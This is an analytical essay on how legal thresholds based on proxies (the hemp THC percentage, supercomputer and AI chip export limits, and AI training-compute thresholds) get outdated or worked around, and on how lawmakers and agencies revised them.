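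The limit is stricter than it needs to be for plants. Cannabis needs about 1% THC to be potentially intoxicating, and Small and Marcus thought flowers at 0.3% were too weak for anyone to bother using as a drug. When they grew 167 seed samples in Ontario, 43% were unsuitable for North American hemp because of their THC levels. In *Statement on the Regulated Maximum of THC in Industrial Hemp Inflorescence* (2021), Small said he had chosen 0.3% on "strictly taxonomic considerations" and now favoured 1%. He had raised the matter with Canada's health department, which did not think it merited action.

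A percentage limit works for a plant because the plant is bulky. A gram of flower at 0.3% contains 3 milligrams of THC, so someone who wanted 15 milligrams would have to consume 5 grams. But Congress applied the same percentage to "all derivatives, extracts, cannabinoids", which need not be bulky.

### Three ways under the limit

The 0.3% limit allows 15 milligrams of THC in a 5-gram sweet. Hemp gummies often contain 2.5 to 10 milligrams each, according to PerezUribe Guinassi in *Part of a federal ban on hemp products has now begun*, so they pass easily. A maker who wants a stronger sweet can make a heavier one. A drink with 20 grams of sugar could hold 60 milligrams even if the water did not count toward its weight. By 2003, Canada and much of the EU had avoided this problem with a separate limit of 10 parts per million for food made from hemp seeds, which would allow only 0.05 milligrams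 in a 5-gram sweet.

The 0.3% limit counted only delta-9 THC, not other intoxicating forms. Delta-8 THC has the same atoms as delta-9 in a slightly different arrangement and is somewhat less potent. Hemp plants produce only traces of it, so testing them for delta-9 alone missed almost nothing. Manufacturers then learned to make delta-8 in quantity from cannabidiol (CBD), a compound in hemp that does not make people high. A vape liquid could consist mostly of delta-8 and still meet the limit.

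Raw flower offered another route. Living cannabis holds most of its THC as an acid, THCA, which has no such effect until heat turns it into THC. The acid loses about 12% of its weight in the process, so the potential total is:

total THC = delta-9 THC + 0.877 × THCA

Flower with 0.2% delta-9 THC and 20% THCA passes a delta-9 test, but lighting it converts THCA to delta-9 THC and brings the total to about 17.7%, or 59 times the limit. The Agriculture Department counted THCA when it tested crops on farms, but under the regulation, published on the government's eCFR site, the crop test does not change the statutory definition of hemp. Sellers argued that flower in a shop had to pass only the delta-9 test. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) disagreed.

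Companies can design products to fall just under a legal limit when the law measures one feature and buyers want another, as chip designers have done with US export limits. A lower hemp limit would not have helped much. At 0.1%, the delta-8 liquid could still pass, growers could breed flower with less delta-9 and just as much THCA, and a confectioner could put the same 15 milligrams into a 15-gram sweet. Hemp farmers would also have lost more varieties that were never useful as a drug.

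### *AK Futures* and the text as written

The first federal appeals court to consider delta-8 did so in a dispute over counterfeits. AK Futures sold delta-8 vaping products under the brand name Cake, which it said had brought in $60 million in nine months. It sued Boyd Street Distro, a Los Angeles wholesaler, for selling fakes. On appeal, Boyd Street did not deny that they were fakes, but argued that the genuine products were illegal and that nobody can own a trademark for illegal goods.

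The Ninth Circuit rejected that argument in *AK Futures LLC v. Boyd Street Distro, LLC* (2022). The court found that the definition of hemp clearly covered "all" derivatives of the plant and tested only their concentration of delta-9 THC, so the method of manufacture made no difference. It added that the DEA seemed to agree, since the agency treated THC as synthetic only if it came from something other than cannabis. Boyd Street also argued that Congress had meant to legalise only industrial hemp. The court replied that if Congress had created a loophole by accident, "then it is for Congress to fix its mistake".

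The best reason for that choice is that the definition of hemp determines who commits a drug crime. Unlike the attacker in *Rogers*, hemp companies plainly relied on the law as it stood. If a court had read an unwritten exception into it, they could have been prosecuted for conduct the text allowed.

The judges would also have had trouble working out what Congress intended. Boyd Street quoted Representative James Comer of Kentucky, who had said in 2018 that he was glad to see "industrial hemp" come off the list of controlled drugs. In November 2026 Comer told his state's hemp association that the crop had "done exactly what I hoped it would do", according to WEKU's *With hemp ban days away, Comer and Paul appeal to Trump* (2026). He was running for governor of a state with a $300 million hemp industry, so the remark is poor evidence of what he thought in 2018. But Mitch McConnell, the Kentucky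 senator who had led the push to legalise hemp, took the opposite side and wrote the provision that would ban most of these products.

One argument against the Ninth Circuit's decision is that the law limits THC because it intoxicates people, yet the court's reading legalised delta-8 THC, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) says has similar effects. The statute also gave some support to a narrower reading. Congress had kept THC on the list of controlled drugs and exempted only THC "in hemp", which could mean the THC a hemp plant contains and not THC that a factory makes from the plant's CBD. The evidence was thin, because the court relied on the company's own uncontradicted statement that its products met the limit, and the ruling was only preliminary. Miller Nash's *The Ninth Circuit Leaves Open the Delta-8 THC Legal Loophole* warned businesses not to treat the ruling as an unlimited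 licence to sell.

The court was probably right to leave the definition alone, because states did not have to wait for Congress. Minnesota adopted its own rules in 2022, including a limit of 5 milligrams of THC per serving. North Carolina tried several times to regulate hemp products and failed, so it still had no age limit or testing requirement in late 2026. That is a drawback of the court's approach, but the state's legislators could have prevented it.

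### Bump stocks and the definition of a machinegun

The U.S. Supreme Court made a similar choice in *Garland v. Cargill* (2024), with much higher stakes. Federal law has long restricted machineguns, which it defines as weapons that fire "automatically more than one shot" by "a single function of the trigger". The definition uses the firing mechanism as a proxy for the danger of very rapid fire.

A bump stock lets a semi-automatic rifle slide back and forth against the shooter's shoulder. The shooter holds the trigger finger still and pushes the barrel forward with the other hand. Recoil drives the rifle back, then the forward push bumps the trigger into the finger again, so the rifle fires 400 to 800 rounds a minute.

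For years, the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) told makers that many bump stocks were not machineguns. In 2017 a gunman in Las Vegas used bump stocks to kill about 60 people at a concert. ATF then changed its interpretation and ordered owners to destroy their bump stocks or hand them in. Michael Cargill, a Texas gun-shop owner, handed in two and sued.

He won six to three. Justice Thomas reasoned that the trigger has to reset and move again before each shot, so every shot is a separate function of the trigger. He also thought the firing was not automatic, because the shooter must keep pushing forward. Justice Sotomayor dissented, arguing that a single function of the trigger means the single action a shooter takes to start continuous fire. Her reading depends on what the shooter does, which seems closer to the danger Congress had in mind than Thomas's focus on the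 moving parts, which inventors can rearrange.

Justice Alito agreed with Thomas about the text but thought that the Congress that wrote the definition would have seen no real difference between the two weapons. He added that Congress might already have banned bump stocks if ATF had kept to its earlier view. An official who stretches a definition reduces the pressure on the legislature to act, but refusing to stretch it does not guarantee a new law. Although Congress eventually acted on hemp, one Republican senator's objection blocked an attempt to pass a bump stock ban quickly in the Senate days after the ruling.

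### The November 2025 repair

Congress rewrote the definition of hemp in the spending law that ended a government shutdown on 12 November 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Change to Federal Definition of Hemp and Implications for Federal Enforcement* sets out the main terms. The new definition applies the 0.3% limit to total THC, including THCA. It excludes products containing cannabinoids (the family of compounds that includes THC and CBD) that the plant cannot make or that were manufactured outside it. A finished product may contain no more than 0.4 milligrams of THC and similar compounds per container.

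Three invented products, all of which pass the old delta-9 test, show how the terms work together.

| Product | THC available to the user | Why it fails the new definition |
|---|---|---|
| 1-gram vape cartridge, 80% delta-8 | 800 mg | Delta-8 counts, and a factory made it |
| 3.5 grams of flower, 0.2% delta-9 and 20% THCA | about 620 mg | Total THC is about 17.7% |
| 5-gram sweet, 0.3% delta-9 | 15 mg | 37.5 times the cap per container |

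The cap matters most, because a maker cannot get around it by adding sugar. Splitting a 5-milligram dose to comply would take 13 containers. Much still depends on the definition of a container, such as whether a box of individually wrapped sweets counts as one or many. Congress left that definition to the FDA, which also had to list the relevant cannabinoids by 10 February 2026, according to FDA Law Blog's *Changes to “Hemp” Definition Set to Close the Farm Bill Loophole* (2026).

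Congress accepted considerable over-inclusion in return. Reed (2026), in *THC ban takes effect in days*, notes that some CBD products made from whole-plant extracts will also lose their legal status. The U.S. Hemp Roundtable, an industry group, estimated that more than 95% of hemp products fall outside the new definition. The group has an interest in a high figure, but the doses on sale make the estimate plausible. An age limit with a cap of 5 or 10 milligrams would have spared many more products but left intoxicating ones on sale.

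### What took effect, and when

The new definition was due to apply from 12 November 2026, a year after Congress passed it. In August the Senate proposed a delay, but Representative Andy Harris, a Maryland Republican, opposed it, according to Roll Call's *Stopgap funding bill’s hemp troubles aren’t over* (2026). President Trump signed a shorter delay on 2 September. It moved most of the changes to 11 December, the day government funding was due to run out (Hasse, *Trump Just Delayed the Hemp Ban*, 2026).

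One part still took effect on the original date in November, when products with cannabinoids that the plant cannot naturally produce stopped being lawful hemp (Angell, 2026, *First Phase Of Renewed Federal Hemp Product Ban Takes Effect*). The effect on shops was small because delta-8 does occur in the plant, so stores kept selling it, whatever its source. Chris Karazin, who runs a hemp company in North Carolina, said many businesses were withdrawing two rarer compounds, HHC and THC-O, because the FDA had still not published its list.

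By 5 December the federal hemp THC ban was six days away. Senators Amy Klobuchar and Tim Sheehy had introduced a bill to replace it with testing, labelling and a minimum age of 21, which Klobuchar wanted to attach to the next funding law. The drinks retailer Total Wine, whose fastest-growing category was THC drinks, was warning customers that those drinks might be gone within a week, according to CBS News' *Federal hemp THC ban looms as Congress returns*.

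High Times' *Washington Is About to Ban Most Hemp THC* counted 16 states where sales would probably continue under state law, 25 where they would stop and nine where the position was unclear. Thirteen of the 16 had not legalised recreational cannabis, so hemp shops there would face no licensed competition. CBS News expected the products to move from bars and liquor stores to cannabis dispensaries in Minnesota. Karazin planned to keep trading under North Carolina law. The Wisconsin Legislative Council (2026) advised that the decision to keep trading depends on how much risk of federal enforcement a business will tolerate, and that banking, tax and postal deliveries could also become harder.

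The gap opened when the Farm Bill became law in December 2018. Congress took almost seven years to vote on a fix, three and a half of them after the *AK Futures* decision, and then allowed 13 months before most of it applied. Difficulty in drafting cannot explain the delay, because the Agriculture Department was already using the total-THC measure for crops. By contrast, the EU had taken just over a year to change the testing age for cattle in Slovenia.

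The years of delay also made the repair harder to carry out, because by 2026 farmers, brewers and a national drinks chain depended on the old definition. On 4 December Comer and Senator Rand Paul asked Trump for another year, to avoid what their letter called the "abrupt extinction of a growing industry".

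## Computer export controls that faster machines overtook

Unlike the hemp limit, which manufacturers made outdated by working around it, a limit on computing speed becomes outdated even if nobody tries to evade it, because ordinary computers get faster every year. The United States has restricted exports of fast computers since the Cold War, and these controls are the closest precedent for the training-compute thresholds in AI laws.

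### Speed as a stand-in for military use

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies used a committee called CoCom to decide which goods to keep from the Soviet bloc. In 1984 the United States and Japan, the two main makers of supercomputers, also agreed to coordinate their exports of these machines. Governments can use fast computers to simulate nuclear explosions, design missiles and break codes. Officials could not know what a buyer would run on a computer, so they used its speed as a proxy for its military usefulness.

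The export controls rated computers by speed in *MTOPS*, or millions of theoretical operations per second. Engineers calculate this figure from a computer's specifications without running it, so it describes what the hardware could do in principle, not how well it does any particular job. That was good enough while supercomputers were rare. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006) told Congress in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* that there were once only a few in the world, almost all from American firms, with speeds in the low hundreds of MTOPS.

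### How ordinary machines reached each limit

In 1992 the Commerce Department, which licenses exports of goods with both civilian and military uses, defined a supercomputer as any computer faster than 195 MTOPS (million theoretical operations per second). Five years later its export office, the Bureau of Export Administration, told Congress that many if not most personal computers were faster than that.

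In January 1996 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers for computer exports. Exporters needed no licence to sell computers to tier 1, mainly Western Europe and Japan, and could sell almost none to tier 4, which included Iran and Libya. Most of the later disputes concerned tier 3, which included China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel.

The table gives the definition of a supercomputer for 1992 and 1994, and for later years the limit above which a sale to tier 3 needed a licence. Many of the machine speeds come from *Export Controls* (2000), a report by GAO, which audits the government for Congress and is now called the Government Accountability Office.

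| Announced | Limit (MTOPS) | Ordinary machines near or above it |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | Many if not most personal computers by 1997 |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | Single chips of 2,000, due in 1998 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military ones | Laptops of 2,000, due in 1998 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 civilian, 6,500 military | New desktops of 6,000 to 12,000 in 2004 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 civilian | Four-processor computers of 24,000, due in late 2000 |
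| August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers | Eight-processor computers of 26,000, due in early 2001 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | Clusters of about 70,000 by 1999 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | A popular 32-processor server of 190,000 |

Two presidents raised the tier 3 limit five times in 30 months. They usually set it at or just above the speed of the next computers that manufacturers expected to sell in large numbers.

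Computers below each limit still had military uses. Engineers designed the F-22 fighter on a Cray supercomputer rated at 958 MTOPS, and a machine of that speed was just as useful for designing a fighter in 2000. Speed was still a rough proxy for military usefulness, but by then anyone could buy that much computing power, so refusing a licence prevented very little.

### The 1998 act and its waiting period

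The 1996 rules left exporters to judge whether a tier 3 buyer was civilian. Seventeen computers then reached a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory illegally. An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty and received the maximum fine of $8.5 million. A Sun Microsystems computer turned up at a Chinese military research institute.

Congress responded in the National Defense Authorization Act for 1998, which President Clinton signed in November 1997. The act required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before sending any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to tier 3. Commerce then had 24 hours to tell the Defense, Energy and State departments and the arms-control agency. If any of them objected within ten days, the exporter had to apply for a licence. According to the Wisconsin Project's *New U.S. Controls on Supercomputers*, the idea began with that organisation, which campaigns against the spread of nuclear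 weapons and had asked Congress to require a licence for every such sale.

To raise the 2,000 figure, the President had to send Congress a report and then wait 180 days. The report had to cover the availability of such computers from other countries, all their potential military uses and the effect of those uses on national security. William Reinsch, who ran export controls at Commerce, predicted that the "absurdity" of the provision would soon become obvious.

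Because of the 180-day wait, the notice level of 28,000 MTOPS that the President announced in August 2000 was in force for only 22 days. It took effect on 26 February 2001, and a level of 85,000 MTOPS replaced it on 20 March, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *White House Announcement* (2006) shows. Congress had by then cut the wait to 60 days for later changes, according to the amended text on the legal research site Counsel Stack.

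But the wait did not do much harm. Bureau officials estimated that chips doubled in capability every 18 months, which means a gain of about 26% in 180 days and 8% in 60. The wait delayed increases only in the notice level, since the President could raise the licence limit at once. Until the notice level rose, exporters had to send in a form and wait ten days.

The inspections were more wasteful. The act required officials to visit every computer above 2,000 MTOPS after it arrived in a tier 3 country, and at first nobody had the power under it to raise that threshold. Congress tied the threshold to the notice level in 1999. In January 2002 a Commerce official still reported a backlog of about 700 visits, some to computers no longer advanced enough to control. The visits also showed only where a computer was, not how its owner used it.

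### What GAO found

GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) examined the reasoning behind the 1996 limits. The administration had relied on a Stanford University study, which held that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already too widespread to control. GAO found no empirical evidence for this in the study. The Defense Department had not assessed the threat from selling faster computers because nobody had asked it to. Officials also could not explain why they had set the military limit at 2,000 MTOPS, well below the speed the study called uncontrollable.

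The Energy Department, which runs the American nuclear weapons laboratories, finished a study in June 1998, more than two years after the change. It found that the value of a fast computer depended on which country bought it. China stood to gain most, especially under a ban on nuclear tests. India and Pakistan had just exploded nuclear devices and could use the test data on computers of 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS. A new nuclear state could manage with personal computers, because it would probably build only simple weapons. The study explains when speed matters, which makes it more convincing than Commerce officials' statement to Congress that speed made little difference to weapons design below 7,000 MTOPS. It also implies that no single speed limit could have suited every country in tier 3.

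By December 2000 GAO was calling the whole system ineffective. The licence limit was 28,000 MTOPS, but people had linked ordinary computers into clusters that reached about 70,000, using parts that anyone could buy. A research centre in India, a tier 3 country, had already built a cluster. A government that could hire good engineers therefore did not need an American supercomputer, although the 70,000 figure somewhat overstated the problem, because officials at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory said that clusters were much harder to run than to build.

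GAO also checked the President's August 2000 report against the law's requirements. The report mentioned 22 military uses of computers. The study behind it listed 172 that ran on machines of up to 28,000 MTOPS, including 47 on machines between the old civilian limit of 20,000 and the new one. The list is weak evidence of what a faster computer makes possible, since a program that American scientists ran at 25,000 MTOPS might also run, more slowly, on a smaller machine. But the administration had no better evidence, and it ignored most of the list.

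MTOPS was also a poor unit. It depended heavily on a processor's clock speed and ignored how quickly the processor could fetch data from memory or exchange it with other processors. In 1997 a group of experts found that actual performance could differ from the calculated figure by a factor of two.

Commerce and Defense rejected GAO's proposal for an expert panel, saying they were already studying the matter, but gave GAO no evidence of such a study. In January 2001 Clinton said he favoured ending the controls and was keeping them only because the 1998 act required it. In 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing the act's provisions. Supporters of MTOPS argued that an imperfect measure was better than none, which is reasonable if the measure still stops some exports.

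### Adjusted Peak Performance

CoCom's successor, a group of 40 countries called the Wassenaar Arrangement, agreed on a new measure in December 2005. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) put it into American rules the following April. The new measure, *Adjusted Peak Performance*, adds up the following figure for every processor in a computer:

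weight × peak rate of calculations on 64-bit numbers

The new limit was 0.75 weighted teraflops, where a teraflop is a trillion calculations per second. The formula multiplies processor speed by 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once, and by 0.3 for all others. A vector supercomputer therefore reaches the limit at about 0.83 teraflops, and a computer with ordinary processors reaches it at 2.5 teraflops.

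The formula corrected two errors in MTOPS. MTOPS had counted the short-number calculations that cheap chips do for sound and video, which overstated the scientific computing power of ordinary machines by up to a factor of two. It had also treated a collection of cheap processors as equal to a vector machine, although vector machines did much better on some important military problems.

Officials did not try to stop clusters with the new limit of 0.75, which they chose partly because Chinese clusters already ranked among the 500 fastest computers in the world. The controls would now cover special-order machines that few companies made, which a licence requirement could keep from a buyer. Narrowing the controls this way seems sensible, and no increase in the MTOPS figure could have achieved it.

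The government adopted a better unit without better justifying the threshold. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the report to Congress again did not fully address the law's three requirements. The notice level also needed raising again, and President Obama later moved it to 3.0.

While converting the old figures to weighted teraflops, officials found a 500-MTOPS provision in the licensing procedures that had applied to nothing since 1998, and admitted that they had "repeatedly overlooked" it. They kept a 6-MTOPS limit in another part of the rules, roughly the speed of an Intel 386 processor from the 1980s, and converted it to 0.00001 weighted teraflops.

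### The AI chips of 2022

On 7 October 2022 the bureau restricted exports of AI chips to China. Under the main test, a chip needed a licence if its processing score was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The score is the chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's A100, a leading chip for AI training, can do about 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 312 × 16, or 4,992.

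The 2006 formula would have been a poor test for this chip, which does fewer than 10 trillion calculations a second on 64-bit numbers. Officials had left calculations on short numbers out of the formula to stop cheap processors from looking too powerful, but AI developers do most of their training with short numbers. A unit can therefore suit one military use and badly understate a chip's capability for another.

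The 2022 test covered only chips that met both of its parts, so Nvidia could avoid it by slowing the connection. It sold Chinese customers the A800, which had the A100's processing power but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second, and later a similarly slowed version of its faster H100. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that this was legal, and that the bureau thought such chips could provide "nearly comparable" ability to train AI models.

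In October 2023 the bureau dropped connection speed from the test but kept the threshold score of 4,800, which brought the A800 under the controls. To prevent another workaround, it also added *performance density*, the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip now falls under the strictest controls if it scores at least 4,800, or if it scores at least 1,600 and has a density of at least 5.92.

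Suppose a company has an 800-square-millimetre chip that scores 8,000. Under a limit on the score alone, it could halve the design and sell customers twice as many chips, each scoring 4,000. Halving the chip leaves its density, the score per square millimetre, at 10, so the smaller chips fail the new test. To pass, the company would have to spread each one over at least 676 square millimetres of silicon, which would make it more expensive.

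The bureau closed the gap in about a year, much faster than Congress dealt with hemp. It used interim final rules, which an agency can put into effect without first asking for public comments. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) argued that a six-month delay in 2022 would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment. Waiting to tighten a control gives buyers time to defeat it, while the wait that the 1998 act required before the President could loosen one cost some American sales.

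### From chips to data centres

An agency that can change a limit quickly can also change it for reasons unrelated to risk. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China in return for a 25% fee to the government, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Five weeks later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect. Officials had presumed they would refuse licences for such chips, but they now consider each application on its merits if the chip scores below 21,000 and has memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

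The H200 scores nearly 16,000, more than three times the 4,800 at which export controls still apply. The new figures cover the H200 and a rival from AMD, the two chips the President had named. The Clinton administration had also fitted its numbers to particular products, but it argued that foreign buyers could get those computers anyway. The bureau's stated reason in 2026 was American leadership in AI. That does not suggest the chips had become less useful to China's armed forces. The bureau did attach conditions, including customer screening and independent testing.

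A Chinese company can also rent computing power in another country without importing chips. The bureau addressed this in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if the exporter knows that the centre will provide more than 12 million points of total processing score to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. That is about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch estimate in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

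The rule adds together the chips in data centres that share work over a network. This addresses GAO's main objection in 2000, that officials controlled single machines while buyers assembled clusters. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule also covers a centre that starts serving such customers after its chips have arrived. The rule's weak point is likely to be its definition of "linked" data centres. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) already suggests that operators consider separating the computing they provide to Chinese companies from the rest.

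The same rule removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from the last days of the Biden administration. The Trump administration had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the scheme, but left it in the regulations for another 18 months. Morrison Foerster says companies could not tell which parts still applied.

### Number, unit or delay

Slow revision was one reason the controls fell behind in the 1990s, and indexing the limits to chip performance would have prevented much of the lag. The civilian limit for tier 3 stayed at 7,000 MTOPS from January 1996 until July 1999. If the government had doubled it every 18 months to keep pace with chips, it would have reached about 35,000 by July 1999, nearly three times the 12,300 that Clinton chose. By January 2002 it would have reached 112,000, below the actual 190,000. Congress's waiting period explains little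 of the delay, because the administration could have raised the licence limit at any time during those three and a half years.

Clusters and the A800 got around the controls because the rules measured the wrong thing. Raising the MTOPS limit would have let larger single machines through, and lowering it would have caught more office computers, but neither would have stopped a buyer from linking uncontrolled machines together. If the bureau had cut its 2022 limit on connection speed from 600 to 300 gigabytes a second, Nvidia could have slowed its chips' connections again. Officials were right to keep the 4,800 threshold in 2023 and change what they measured.

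The most persistent failure was in choosing the number for the limit. Officials based it on what companies were about to sell because that information was available, while the government was not collecting the intelligence needed to work out what a particular country could do with a faster computer. Indexing the limit would have repeated this mistake automatically. A better unit would have measured computing power more accurately, but officials still would not have known how much of it was dangerous.

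The bureau is taking comments on the November rule until 19 January 2027. Companies could reasonably question the rule's 12 million points by asking what a Chinese developer can do with 750 of these chips that it cannot do with 400. Officials had no answer when GAO asked a similar question about 2,000 MTOPS in 1998.

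## How well AI training-compute thresholds still track risk

Export officials rated computers by speed. Lawmakers who regulate AI use the total computation that went into training a model, and treat a large total as a sign that the model could do serious damage. The United States, the European Union and three US states have adopted thresholds of this kind since 2023. By December 2026 Anthropic, a leading AI company, had said that most of the models it released that year were below the states' threshold.

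### Counting the operations

*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single calculation such as multiplying two decimal numbers. Even slow chips can reach any total if they run for long enough.

A language model learns by predicting the next *token*, a word or piece of a word, in a huge body of text. Its *parameters* are the numbers that training adjusts. For each token, the computers need about two operations per parameter to make the prediction and about four more to work out the adjustments. That gives a rule of thumb:

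training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024 and reported that the model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. Training therefore took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, nearly four times the EU's threshold of 10^25 but well under half the 10^26 threshold in the state laws.

Engineers can also estimate training compute from the chips used. Meta reported using about 30.8 million Nvidia H100 hours to train Llama. Each H100 can do up to 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so at full speed the chips would have done 1.1 × 10^26 operations. In practice, chips spend much of their time waiting for data, and Meta's did about 35% of that total. An estimate based on chip capacity would therefore put Llama just over 10^26, although the number of operations actually performed was far lower. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines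 accept either method, but a chip-based estimate has to account for how busy the chips were.

### The lines in the laws

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 was the first of these rules. Companies had to tell the federal government when they were training a model with more than 10^26 operations, how they were protecting it from theft, and what their safety tests had found. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, because a small specialised model might help someone design a pathogen. The order also covered clusters of chips that could in theory do 10^20 operations a second, enough to reach 10^26 in less than 12 days. These figures were provisional, and the Commerce Department was supposed to replace them. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had done so.

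Article 51 of the EU's AI Act (2024) instead singles out general-purpose models with "systemic risk", mainly those with "high-impact capabilities", defined as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its cumulative training compute is greater than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, and may argue that its model is an exception that poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold. Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, reduce the risks, secure them against theft and report serious incidents.

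The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model, without a presumption, as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material modification by the developer. Anyone who trains such a model must publish information about it on release and report certain incidents. The California Legislature's *CA SB53* also requires those developers that had more than $500 million in revenue the year before to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and send the state summaries of how they assess the danger from using their own models internally.

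The two tests are cumulative, so a company with $50 billion in revenue whose models each used 9 × 10^25 operations would have no duties as a frontier developer.

According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, legislators narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns. They excluded models below the compute threshold, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million and removed the Attorney General's power to adjust definitions by regulation. The law still requires the Department of Technology to recommend changes each year in light of technical developments, as the Governor of California (2025) announced on signing it.

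New York's RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026, and Illinois's SB 315 of July 2026 use the same 10^26 threshold. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison by the Washington think tank AEI, groups the three state laws together because they all rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

| Rule | Training compute above | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023, rescinded 2025) | 10^26, or 10^23 for biological models | Reports to the federal government |
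| EU AI Act, Article 51 (2024) | 10^25 | Presumption of systemic risk, which the developer may rebut |
| California SB 53 (2025) | 10^26 | Publication and incident reports, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue |
| New York RAISE Act (amended 2026) | 10^26 | Similar to California |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | 10^26 | Similar to California |

### Why lawmakers chose compute

Before training begins, a developer knows roughly how much compute it will use, because it has to reserve the chips. Tests of a finished model can't provide this advance notice. A legal duty based on compute can therefore start while there is still time to prepare for it, and officials can check the figure against records of chips bought or rented.

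The figure is also a fair guide to who can afford the paperwork. At the rate Meta's chips achieved, 10^26 operations take about 81 million H100 hours. If an hour costs $2, that is about $160 million, far beyond the budget of a university or a small start-up.

Training compute used to be a good guide to what a model could do. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI found that a language model's errors in predicting text fell smoothly as its developers used more compute. GPT-3, released that year, took about 3 × 10^23 operations to train. Outside estimates for GPT-4, which was released in 2023 and was far more capable, are around 2 × 10^25, nearly 70 times as many. Officials in 2023 had no reliable test for dangerous abilities, and the size of the training run was the best available substitute.

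The choice of 10^26 operations had less justification than the choice to measure compute. Nobody had shown that some danger begins at 10^26 and is absent at half that amount. The threshold was about five times the estimated training compute of GPT-4, so no publicly known model crossed it when Biden signed the order. Officials had based it on the next generation of models, much as the Clinton administration had based its export limits on the next generation of computers.

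Governor Gavin Newsom of California raised part of this problem in 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier safety bill that combined the threshold of 10^26 operations with a training cost of more than $100 million. He objected that smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous as the ones it covered. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same compute threshold.

### More models above the line

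The European and American compute thresholds have drifted in opposite directions from the risks they stand in for, because those risks differ. The EU aims to cover models that match the most advanced ones, a standard that rises as those models improve. California's law targets a fixed amount of damage from one incident, either more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in losses.

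Growth in computing power mainly affects the EU threshold of 10^25 operations. According to *Data Insights*, from the research group Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Training runs that very few companies could afford in 2023 have become ordinary. By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10^25, from 12 developers. That year, Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast 103 to 306 such models by the end of 2028, with 45 to 148 above 10^26.

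A hundred models cannot all be among the most advanced, so if the forecast is right, the EU's presumption will cover many that are years behind. Their developers will have to notify the Commission and argue for an exemption that the Act describes as exceptional. The same growth would not in itself make California's threshold wrong, because the law should cover all hundred models if each can help someone build a biological weapon.

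### Better algorithms

Models can now reach the same performance with less compute, which is a problem for California's threshold. Developers have found better ways to design models, choose training data and use each chip. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models was halving about every eight months. At that pace, it would have fallen to about one twenty-third over the three years after Biden's order. Performance that took 10^26 operations in October 2023 would then have taken about 4 × 10^24 in October 2026, below even the European threshold.

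The estimate comes from tests of general language ability, and nobody knows whether the compute needed for dangerous abilities falls at the same pace. But a well-documented case from early 2025 is consistent with the estimate. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on an earlier model, V3, which uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb puts V3's training compute at about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, one-thirtieth of the American threshold. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, then one of the strongest models available, on many tests of mathematics and coding.

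Much of the recent improvement in AI models comes after *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts tasks such as writing working code and training strengthens the behavior that succeeded. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, published figures separating the two stages on 4 December 2026. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, an article on a Chinese technology news site, reproduces his figures for four OpenAI models. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The capability score is Anthropic's internal version of an index that Epoch AI developed.

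| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

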